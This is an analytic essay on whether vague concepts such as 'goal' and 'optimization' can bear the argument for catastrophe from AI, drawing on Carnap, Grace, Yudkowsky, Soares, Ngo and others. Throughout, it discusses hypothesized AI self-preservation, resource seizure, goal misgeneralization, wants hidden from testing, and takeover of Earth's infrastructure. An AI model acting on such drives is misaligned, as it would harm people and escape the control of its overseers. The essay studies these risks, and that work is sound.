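# Scientific concepts that came before their theories, and what they show about "goal" and "optimization" in AI

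## Why it matters whether "goal" and "optimization" can be trusted undefined

A pre-theoretic concept is one that people use before anyone has a precise theory of what it refers to. Engineers building steam engines used the concept of heat decades before thermodynamics, and biologists mapped genes on chromosomes long before they knew what genes were made of. Such a concept may turn out to name something real, or it may turn out to be like phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning wood gave off, but which does not exist.

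This history has become a point of dispute in the debate about artificial intelligence. The case for expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI relies heavily on the words "goal" and "optimization", and researchers have no agreed formal definition of either. Informally, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps steering toward when obstacles and circumstances change. Optimization is pushing the world, or some variable in it, toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering. These informal definitions work in conversation, but it is less clear that they can support an argument about machines nobody has built yet.

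### The argument, and where a change of meaning would break it

The people who press the argument hardest are the pessimists, who hold that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would very probably end in catastrophe. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Without its details, the argument goes like this:

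1. Training produces very capable systems, in time more capable than people.
2. Systems that capable pursue goals.
3. Their goals differ from the ones their developers intended.
4. Pursuing those goals brings the systems into conflict with humans, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
5. The systems are capable enough to win that conflict.

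Writers divide the case for existential risk from AI in different ways. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, splits it into three parts and then lists the gaps she sees. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, follows the book's chapters: machines will pursue ends, those ends will be ones nobody asked for, the machines will do better by taking resources that people live on, and they will be able to take those resources. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the basic argument has stayed much the same over the years and does not depend on a sudden "takeoff" in AI capabilities, though people sometimes treat that as essential.

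"Optimization" matters most between the first two steps. Training is optimization in a fairly exact sense, because an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system's numerical parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure. But a system produced by optimization need not be an optimizer itself. Richard Ngo's essay *AGI safety from first principles* quotes a definition from Hubinger and colleagues, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Grace describes a machine that would not meet this definition. It has an enormous stock of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") and reliably tidies a house without ever searching for a way to do so. Training could have shaped all of these reflexes, but there would be no reason to expect the machine to find strange new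 ways to tidy a house, or to cope well in a building unlike the ones it was trained in.

Leaving "goal" undefined is riskier, because the word appears in three of the five steps. Grace objects that the kind of goal-directedness capable systems plausibly have may not be the kind that leads to conflict. Utility maximization is one kind that does. A utility maximizer scores every outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Such a system has a reason to control anything that helps it bring about high-scoring outcomes. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people have a reason to compete for it.

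Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward an outcome without being full agents, and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. Far along the spectrum is a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. A company that wants useful work from its AI has good reason to stop well short of the mining empire. Time limits also matter, since someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not use up the clock raising money for better chess. So "capable systems pursue goals" could be true of many systems for which "pursuing goals brings conflict with humans" is false.

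The claim that an AI system's goals will differ from the intended ones is also ambiguous. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) distinguishes two cases. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal diverges from what they meant in ways they did not foresee. In goal misgeneralization, a system develops a goal that matches the intended one perfectly during training but diverges from it afterwards. These descriptions use "goal" for what the designers intended, what they specified, and what the trained system ends up steering toward. Only the last of these can bring the system into conflict with anyone, so a researcher who finds a flaw in the specified objective still has to show that the system pursues that objective.

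Philosophers have lately worked hardest on the step from goals to conflict. It rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains by separating final goals, which a system ultimately aims at, from instrumental goals, which are only stepping stones. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are stepping stones to nearly anything, so a system is likely to adopt them whatever its final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that the leading defences do not establish one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the lesson of earlier critics to be that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. (A formalization gives a concept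 or claim a precise form, usually mathematical, from which people can derive results or make measurements.)

The pessimists think the gap between weak and strong goal pursuit closes as capability grows. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, also on the book's website, they say that an AI "wants" something when it behaves as though it does, reliably steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They expect AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things to end up wanting things in this sense. *The Road to Wanting* also uses the thermostat, describing its behaviour as "a little bit like" wanting and a first step toward the full thing. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They may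 be right, but whether hard tasks push machines from the thermostat's end of the spectrum toward the other is a question about machines that no definition of "want" can settle.

### The charge, and the reply from precedent

The objection is that the words are underspecified. They may cover several different things, and an argument may slide from one to another unnoticed. *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to expect this. Nearly all the actors that people watch closely are other people, whose minds work much like their own. Traits that go together in humans may occur separately elsewhere, and people have rarely had to apply the everyday word "wanting" to such cases. Another post states its objection in its title, *agency is not a natural kind*, where a natural kind is a grouping found in nature and not only in our habits of sorting.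 A commenter replied that agency is as much a natural kind as various concepts in biology.

That answer is a small instance of the reply from precedent: science has often reasoned well with concepts it could not define. If Anyone Builds It makes the reply on behalf of "intelligence". Someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry, and humans made fire long before they understood combustion. Defenders of "goal" and "optimization" can point to a respectable list of concepts that were in use before their theories:

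- Life is what plants, animals and microbes have and stones lack; biologists still argue over how to define it.
- Energy is the quantity whose total stays fixed while motion, heat and electricity turn into one another.
- Heat is what passes from a hot body to a colder one, and experimenters were measuring it in the eighteenth century.
- The gene is the unit of inheritance, which had its name by 1909, decades before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

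Critics have a list as well:

- Phlogiston was the burning-stuff of the chemists, until oxygen gave them a better account of fire.
- Vital force was a special power that was meant to explain why living matter does things that dead matter cannot.
- The ether was a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed filled all space, so that light waves would have something to travel through.

The people who used the concepts on the critics' list were often very good scientists, and the words felt meaningful to them. Yudkowsky himself describes how this happens in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, which cites Lord Kelvin on living creatures and lists signs of an empty explanation. One sign is that the phenomenon is as mysterious after the answer as it was before.

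Chemists gave up phlogiston but kept the concept of fire, so this history gives no quick verdict on concepts that came before their theories. "Fire" is a phenomenon concept, a label for something people observe, whatever causes it. "Phlogiston" was a posited cause, something chemists assumed to exist in order to explain fire. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends treating "intelligence" as a phenomenon concept, attached to what a system can do rather than to the processes inside it. "Goal" is harder to place because it can mean either a pattern of steering that anyone may observe or something inside the machine that makes it steer.

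### How a vague concept becomes an exact one

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of what happens when a loose concept is brought into a precise theory, most fully in 1950. He called the process explication, which means replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, for use in some theory. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the work into two phases. People first make the old concept as clear as they can in ordinary words, mostly by giving cases where it plainly does or does not apply. Then they introduce the new concept with explicit rules for its use.

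Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters. It should be more exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many laws or generalizations. It should also be simple, though simplicity counts only once the other three criteria are met.

His example of warmth illustrates the criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the concept develops from "warm", which sorts things, to "warmer than", which orders them, to temperature, which gives them a number, such as 25 degrees. Temperature is similar to felt warmth, since what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. A thermometer makes it exact. It is fruitful because it appears in laws, such as the one that relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature.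 The imperfect match with felt warmth isn't treated as a problem. When a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, physicists go by the thermometer.

The concept of fish changed more deeply. The everyday concept suited fishmongers and included whales. Zoologists needed a different one, which Carnap gave the Latin name *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. It excluded whales, though they had been clear cases of fish in everyday speech. Carnap accepted this because the new concept was more useful to biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a recent parallel in the 2006 definition of "planet", which kept eight planets and excluded Pluto.

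When a precise theory arrives, a pre-theoretic concept can survive, be revised or be eliminated. It survives if scientists keep it nearly as it was, as with warmth and temperature. It is revised if they alter or split it, as with fish, and eliminated if they drop it because it names nothing, as with phlogiston. The philosopher W. V. Quine used "elimination" more broadly in his slogan "explication is elimination", which covers replacing a troublesome expression with a better one, whether or not the old one named anything.

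Carnap thought that a single loose concept could have several exact successors, or explicata, each good for a different purpose, and that none was the only correct one. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. This seems too strong as a complaint about explication in general, since the original problem is sometimes only a confusion caused by the old words. But it is a fair worry about AI. Someone might define "goal" exactly and prove a theorem about goals in that sense without establishing whether the theorem applies to the systems that frightened people.

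### Three claims that need separate support

People who argue from precedent tend to conflate three claims: that a concept refers to something real, that it will get a precise definition, and that a given inference that uses it is sound. An inference is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

A concept can refer to something real even if no one ever defines it exactly. Life may be such a concept, and Carnap accepted that some psychological concepts might never have an adequate numerical version. An exact definition also doesn't guarantee that anything fits it. Utility maximization is defined very exactly, but Grace points out that it is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals, including humans, falls short of it.

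Soundness is a further question, as Carnap's own work on confirmation shows. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, but two plausible rules about confirmation together imply that anything confirms anything. The first is that evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. The second is that whatever confirms a claim also confirms what follows from it. Suppose a coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads and there is, independently, a one-in-a-thousand chance of snow in Cairo tomorrow. If the coin lands heads, the chance of "heads and snow" doubles from one in two thousand to one in a thousand, so by the first rule the result confirms "heads and snow". "Snow in Cairo" follows from "heads and snow", so by the second rule the result also confirms snow in Cairo. The same argument works for any other evidence and claim.

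The meaning of "confirms" changes halfway through the argument. In the first sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H if it raises H's probability, P(H | E) > P(H). In the second, E confirms H if it makes H likely, with P(H | E) above some threshold. The coin confirms "heads and snow" in the first sense, but the rule about what follows from a claim holds only in the second. The inference was bad even though confirmation was a real concept and eventually got two precise definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Carnap himself failed to distinguish the two senses in places in his first edition.

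Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring the same kind of charge against the argument about AI, with "intelligence" as the word whose meaning shifts. They say explicitly that they are not just complaining about undefined terms. In their reconstruction, one premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept each premise on its own reading, but argue that the first concerns general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second concerns skill at finding means to given ends. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. If both are about finding means to given ends, it is unclear how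 something like a chess program would ever act outside its game and become a danger.

A defender can answer that a system skilled enough at finding means, across enough kinds of situation, would be out of human control whether or not it ever reflected on its goals. That seems a strong answer. It fixes one meaning of "intelligence" and checks both premises against it, and the forest fire doesn't help with that check. *If Anyone Builds It* says that if machines start turning the Earth's surface into their own infrastructure, people will die whatever the definition of intelligence. No doubt they would, but the five steps have to establish whether machines would ever start.

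## The view that words like "goal" already track something real

Defenders of the word "goal" make a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that the word names a real regularity, which people can recognize before they can define it. The strong claim is that this regularity already justifies confident forecasts about machines far more capable than any that exist. Yudkowsky and Soares hold both, though the online resources for their 2025 book argue mostly for the modest claim. In 2021, the researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on the strong claim, asking what his theory of goal pursuit had ever predicted.

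### Fire, stars and handaxes

The forest-fire example shows that ignorance doesn't protect people, but it doesn't show that any particular word refers to something real. To argue that a word can, Yudkowsky and Soares point to outcomes that keep recurring. Their first example in *If Anyone Builds It* is that humans have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry seventy-seven times in the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have never won it. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that accounts for the difference.

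*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the book's website, gives a more general form of the argument. Someone living thousands of years ago could have guessed that people would one day understand fire, because it burned in many places in much the same way each time, and anyone who had started one fire could start another. Last week's winning lottery numbers have no such pattern behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that things that happen repeatedly happen for a reason, and chemists eventually found the reason for fire. Heating lets matter rearrange itself into more tightly bound forms, and the spare energy comes out as more heat. People understand fire even though perhaps nobody will ever predict which fragment of a log becomes the first ember to float off to the west.

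Intelligence also recurs across different tasks. More or less the same genes that built brains able to chip handaxes built the brains that invented agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors. Humans might instead have needed a specially evolved brain region for every new skill, much as a bee's brain suits it to building hives but not dams. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if neuroscientists had found a region just for nuclear reactors, it would have been reasonable to suspect that intelligence has no deep principles.

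This is a decent argument for the modest claim, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares say what would have counted against it. But a word can track a real regularity and still group the wrong things together, as in their other example, the night sky. Planets look like stars to the naked eye but turned out to be different, so the old word "star" covered two kinds of thing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something close to this about their own field, where they think many of today's concepts would probably need refining or replacing as the science matured.

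Critics count vital force among the words that named nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson, that the vitalists mistook a gap in their own knowledge for a permanent mystery. They quote Lord Kelvin, who still believed in 1903 that biologists were returning to a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Both lessons seem fair, since living things could be explained without a vital force.

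### Defining intelligence by its work

A physicist asked what an engine is might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as something that isn't one. If pressed for a definition, the physicist might say that an engine turns some other form of energy into motion. This definition leaves out the insides, which have very little in common between a rocket and a hamster. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by the work it does. They divide that work into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about some outcomes rather than others. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games of chess.

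They chose this division because each half has mathematics behind it. Suppose an AI thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports 80%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the scheme trains it to exaggerate. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as 0.64, which omits the second term, but the conclusion is the same.) Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the problem. The average reward for reporting a probability p is then 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.8. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether the trainers ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two.

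John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about steering. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as though it had probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Anyone can check the beliefs against the world, but the utility function can be anything. So excellent predictors tend to agree, but those who are excellent at steering may pursue opposing outcomes, like two generals on opposite sides of a war.

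Aesop's fox illustrates the waste. He leaps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. Suppose he later refuses them when he could get them with almost no effort. Either he wasted energy leaping for grapes he didn't want, or he is now missing out on grapes he does want.

The theorem's utility function is a possible exact successor to the concept of a "goal". But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and they draw the looser conclusion that a mind that does any difficult task very effectively must "in some sense" be doing both kinds of work. The strength of that claim depends heavily on what "in some sense" means. The theorem doesn't establish how close a real machine comes to the ideal, or over what range of situations its preferences stay stable.

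### From rocks to planners

Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a matter of behaviour. In *Learning to Want*, they explain that an AI can want something whether or not it has anything like human desires or feelings. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they trace "wantlike" behaviour from its simplest forms. A rock rolling downhill doesn't show wantlike behaviour, though a physicist might say loosely that it wants to be closer to the centre of the Earth. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom of the mountain, they would start to say that it behaved as though it wanted to be lower down.

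A thermostat does a little of this. Two welded strips of metal bend as the temperature changes and switch on the heater below 70°F or the air conditioning above 74°F, so the house stays in that range in many kinds of weather. Similar mechanisms are common in the chemistry of cells, and Yudkowsky and Soares list amoebas and thermostats among the simple things that behave in a wantlike way. But a thermostat cannot predict, search or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater.

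Their next example is the *Sphex* wasp, which the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described. The wasp drags a dead cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there, and inspects the burrow before taking the cricket inside. While one wasp was in her burrow, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance, and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and she did the same thing each time. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The second wasp looks more like an animal that is after a result, though Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a slightly less rigid set of reflexes could explain her behaviour.

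They suggest that a beaver goes further. Its brain probably has the capacity to hold an aim such as stopping a leak, choose between ways of doing it, and learn that twigs of a certain colour tend to break. They admit that this is speculation.

Generality increases along this series. For example, a driver who has memorized a list of turns can follow only one route, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan routes they have never driven. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept producing animals more like the second driver because general strategies get around more obstacles. They also argue that the benefit comes gradually, because if flexible thinking were useless below the human level, mice would have kept spider-sized brains and saved the energy.

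The series makes it hard to believe that a sharp line separates systems with goals from systems without them. It is weaker evidence that wanting is a single property that systems have to different degrees. A thermostat, for example, holds to its target more persistently than any beaver but never learns. Persistence, learning and planning seem to increase together from wasp to beaver to human, but natural selection shaped all of those animals, and engineers may combine the same traits differently.

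In a 2023 post, Soares argued that the ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting, and that this combination is close to unavoidable. AI systems at the time did badly at long projects such as novel large-scale engineering, and they also showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares considered these to be nearly the same fact. Long projects in the real world involve surprises, and a system that drifts toward a new target whenever something goes wrong won't finish. A system that does finish must keep returning to the same target despite obstacles, and Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this persistence. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

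He also claimed, while admitting that he gave even less argument for it, that a system's target may differ from the one it was trained on. For example, humans came to want good meals and warm nights, which once went along with having many descendants, but they later invented birth control, which let them satisfy those wants while having fewer children.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that more powerful systems are probably more likely to want things in this sense, but that Soares overstated the connection. Christiano was most concerned about what people would infer from it. Suppose a language model, when asked how to achieve some result, gives good plans that adapt to obstacles. By Soares's definition it wants that result, but its users can change what it wants by asking for something else. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems having wants that people can't control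 and can't reliably detect by testing. One defender agreed that a system whose users set its wants would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting things. That reply preserves the definition, but it doesn't show that wanting things leads to conflict.

### Whether expected utility is a deep theory

The 2021 exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about expected utility theory, which describes utility maximizers and underlies this picture of wanting. Yudkowsky thinks the theory applies far beyond economics, where students usually learn it. Ngo wasn't sure whether it was deep or shallow, and asked whether its successful predictions in economics were important evidence for it.

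Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Human brains evolved on the savanna, and the same kind of brain later got people to the Moon. No early human's survival had ever depended on rocketry, so evolution must have produced a fairly general ability to find paths to a desired result. Ngo answered that he was asking instead for successful predictions that people had made using the theory.

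He wanted advance predictions, claims derived from a theory before the result that tests them is known. These guard against the common mistake of overestimating how much the known facts favour a theory because it fits them elegantly. Yudkowsky replied that expected utility rarely gets credit for new predictions because common sense has already made most of them. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by natural selection. It predicts, for example, that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary critic, Simplicio, complains that everyone already knew people like orgasms. Yudkowsky thought Simplicio had overlooked the main evidence, which is that organisms might have wanted anything, such as to roll down hills, and the evolutionary theory explains why they want activities associated with reproduction instead. Expected utility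 likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he said people have misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that this is very hard to detect without asking them for advance predictions. He found it strange that a theory could have such strong implications for things nobody can yet check but add nothing new about things people can check. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimizers, natural selection and humans, both already familiar. He said people can either reason carefully about those two or claim to be too modest to try and then rely on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought that with so few examples, it was even worse that the theory had predicted nothing new about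 either.

Yudkowsky made one prediction about AI. He said that if people train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and will roughly multiply those weights to decide how to spend limited resources. This was a forecast about future systems, but Ngo had asked for past successes.

They also disagreed about what sort of theory expected utility is. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction had ever come from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that if those count, so does every algorithm that uses expected utility, and he thought that was too easy a success. In a later comment he distinguished empirical theories, such as Newton's account of gravity, which led astronomers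 to Neptune, from valid forms of reasoning, such as probability, which people properly trust on other grounds. Ngo thought that expected utility is well defined only in narrow, artificial settings, and that extending it beyond them might be like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows.

Yudkowsky's distinction is a good one, but it doesn't answer Ngo. Arithmetic is valid everywhere, yet someone counting raindrops still has to make sure they don't run together. Similarly, we need evidence to know whether a trained machine's behaviour has the structure that expected utility theory describes, and Ngo wanted to see that tested.

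Late in the argument, Yudkowsky used perpetual motion to explain how he sets his level of confidence. He is very confident when he has a detailed formal theory that has made detailed, correct advance predictions. Otherwise he says how things look to him and watches for a "miracle", his word for an unexpected development that might save the situation. "If this was a matter of thermodynamics, I wouldn't even be talking like this," he told Ngo. He would have said that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would have been no debate.

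So Yudkowsky was contrasting his view of AI with thermodynamics, not claiming that the two are equally certain. He then compared himself to someone lost in a forest who can guess which way is north, and said it would be a mistake to walk on as confidently as if he had a map. It was still a firm guess. When Ngo asked earlier in the conversation whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was more or less than 10%, Yudkowsky said less, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

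Yudkowsky has also asked people not to call these replies his "main argument", because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions and would have answered different questions differently (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*).

### A testable prediction about bacteria

In the comments on the exchange, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, made the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Bacteria need several resources at once, such as amino acids, membrane lipids and ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. They can often convert one substance into another and back again, which helps when the outside supply varies. Running both conversions at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the cell would shut one down, depending on which substance was more abundant.

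Expected utility theory extends this to a whole network of reactions. According to Wentworth, it should be possible at any moment to assign a value to every substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Take two substances, A and B. One reaction uses up a unit of ATP to turn A into B, and another turns B back into A. The values in this table are invented for illustration:

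| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of ATP | A + ATP → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is scarce | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 in, 5 out: allowed | 5 in, 2 out: suppressed |
| B is plentiful | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 in, 2 out: suppressed | 2 in, 4 out: allowed |

No choice of values allows both reactions at once. The first requires B to be worth at least as much as A and ATP together, and the second requires A to be worth at least as much as B. Both can hold only if ATP is worth nothing, but ATP is valuable to a cell that needs energy. With two substances, this is little more than common sense. With hundreds, a single set of values has to fit every reaction, so a biologist who measured which reactions were running could find that no such set exists. Wentworth said that he had seen no experimental results either way.

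He also sketched a prediction about resources that an organism stores, such as fat. Their value should be a consistently weighted average of their values in the different environments the organism might meet next. He expected the simple version to fail in some cases. Cells that send signals sometimes burn energy just to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and the values in the table don't include what information is worth.

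Wentworth had said that if a prediction failed, the organism was probably doing something useful that nobody had understood yet. Another commenter objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any result. Wentworth replied that this explanation is itself a prediction, because biologists can examine the anomaly, and finding no hidden purpose behind the wasted energy would count very heavily against the theory. The commenter accepted this, and scientists often treat theories they have reason to trust in the same way. But someone has to decide when to stop looking, because an inventive biologist can usually think of one more purpose that a reaction might serve.

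Ngo called the prediction very useful and thought that collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to narrow the disagreement. But even if the prediction were fully confirmed, it would show only that natural selection has made bacteria use resources efficiently, which they can do without planning anything. The pessimists fear consequentialism in machines, which in this debate means choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to. Wentworth himself separates consequentialism from consistent trade-offs like those the bacteria make. He says that either can occur without the other, and he knew of no good mathematical formulation of consequentialism.

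### Aiming a rocket without calculus

If the concepts are still this unsettled, it may make sense to work on them before building anything that depends on them. Yudkowsky argued for this in a 2018 dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. In it, Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and adjusting on the way. Beth works at an institute that stands in for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization. She doesn't think anyone knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, and suspects the right path may not involve pointing at the Moon.

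Beth's institute studies how fast an ideal cannonball must go to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. In Yudkowsky's analogy, this corresponds to his own institute's abstract work on idealized agents. Alfonso keeps objecting that nobody plans to fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth agrees, and says she isn't giving design advice. She is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who understood enough to land a rocket on the Moon would find it easy. Her colleagues also keep getting stuck when they try to work out an object's position from its changing acceleration, which requires calculus.

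*An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would help a first flight to the Moon but says it wouldn't be enough, because many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory.

This dialogue is in some tension with the claim that words like "goal" are already good enough to reason with, because Beth's complaint is that people are confused about the basic concepts. A pessimist can reply that it takes less understanding to doubt that a rocket will arrive than to make it arrive. Beth admits she can't prove that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss, but her simplified calculations suggest it will, and she sees no reason why real-world complications should make the trip easier. That much is reasonable, because there are many more ways to miss the Moon than to land on it. But a rocket that misses the Moon usually harms nobody outside the rocket. The argument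 about AI depends on the miss being a disaster, and some readers pointed out that the analogy leaves this out.

### A real regularity and a failed forecast

Yudkowsky thinks one of his own forecasts went wrong even though the concept behind it was sound. In 2008 he debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, and much of his argument relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gains to improve it further. Developers later got powerful capabilities in a more boring way, by training with far more computing power.

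In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky called this a foreseeable mistake but denied that the concept was to blame. He thought his claims about recursive self-improvement might still be true of systems that reached that stage, but other things were also true and had happened first, so he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject.

Ngo replied that a forecast always also assumes that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even if every claim about the abstraction is right. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly.

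Forecasts about goals also need the premise that goals will decide the outcome. Steering toward outcomes may be as real a regularity as fire, but other facts about how developers build and use AI may still matter more to what happens. Yudkowsky answered that another surprising revolution is quite possible, but that expecting one with the particular benefits people need is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. That is a good reply to someone counting on a rescue, but Ngo's claim was weaker, and it seems right. He argued that if surprises of that size are likely, people should be less confident that any one abstraction will decide the outcome, even when they can't say which surprise is coming.

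## The view that these words may name nothing definite

Some critics accept that people and machines show something like goals, but doubt that anyone can draw conclusions from this about machines far more capable than today's. Ngo set out this doubt in a 2018 essay, three years before he asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions. Other critics go further and doubt that the word "goal" names anything at all.

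### Momentum or fitness

Physicists can write an equation for momentum, mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on evolutionary fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo didn't think they had just not found it yet. An organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about its body, genes and surroundings. Thick fur, for example, makes a fox fitter in the Arctic but less fit in the Sahara.

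Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like fitness. Someone who says momentum will tend to expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo leaned toward fitness, mainly because the intelligence of humans, animals and neural networks is messy. People cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which he counted as evidence for momentum. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't mean fitness has a simple formula.

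We predict each other fairly well by assuming consistent beliefs and goals. If a colleague wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen, she will probably go to the kitchen. People who reason about advanced AI extend this model to a far smarter agent with fixed beliefs and goals. Ngo also wondered whether this is like using Newtonian physics in place of relativity, which works well except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about space. A caveman knows that moving things slow down unless something pushes them, and that dropped things fall. His daily experience would give him no reason to expect these beliefs to fail in orbit.

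Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agents, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists built the theory of evolution around fitness even though the concept is messy, and then built further theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski wanted a similar theory for agents. Another commenter added that fitness has a good definition, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, and that mathematical models of evolution use it regularly.

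A critic of Demski's view answered that a loose theory supports only conclusions that follow from it in a few steps. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can see fairly directly why doctors shouldn't overuse antibiotics. Computer engineers can reason through many more steps because logic gates behave almost exactly as their theory predicts, so engineers can safely build one layer of design on another. If the theory of agents is only as exact as the theory of fitness, it may support some sound warnings about AI, but not a long chain of deductions. Demski thought that an argument could still be trustworthy if it needed only a few assumptions, each very likely. Computer security often works this way, without an exact model of the attacker. That seems right, but the case for catastrophe has five steps, and people dispute several of them.

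Ngo later narrowed his point, saying that comparing the fitness of two organisms makes sense but that "perfect fitness" probably doesn't. He suspected the same of "perfect rationality", and Demski partly agreed. Ngo's doubt is a problem for anyone who studies ideal agents to learn about real ones, because there may be no single ideal that real agents approach as they get smarter.

Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the view he criticized. He even thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind doesn't resolve the question about cavemen, but critics can no longer cite him as someone who agrees with them.

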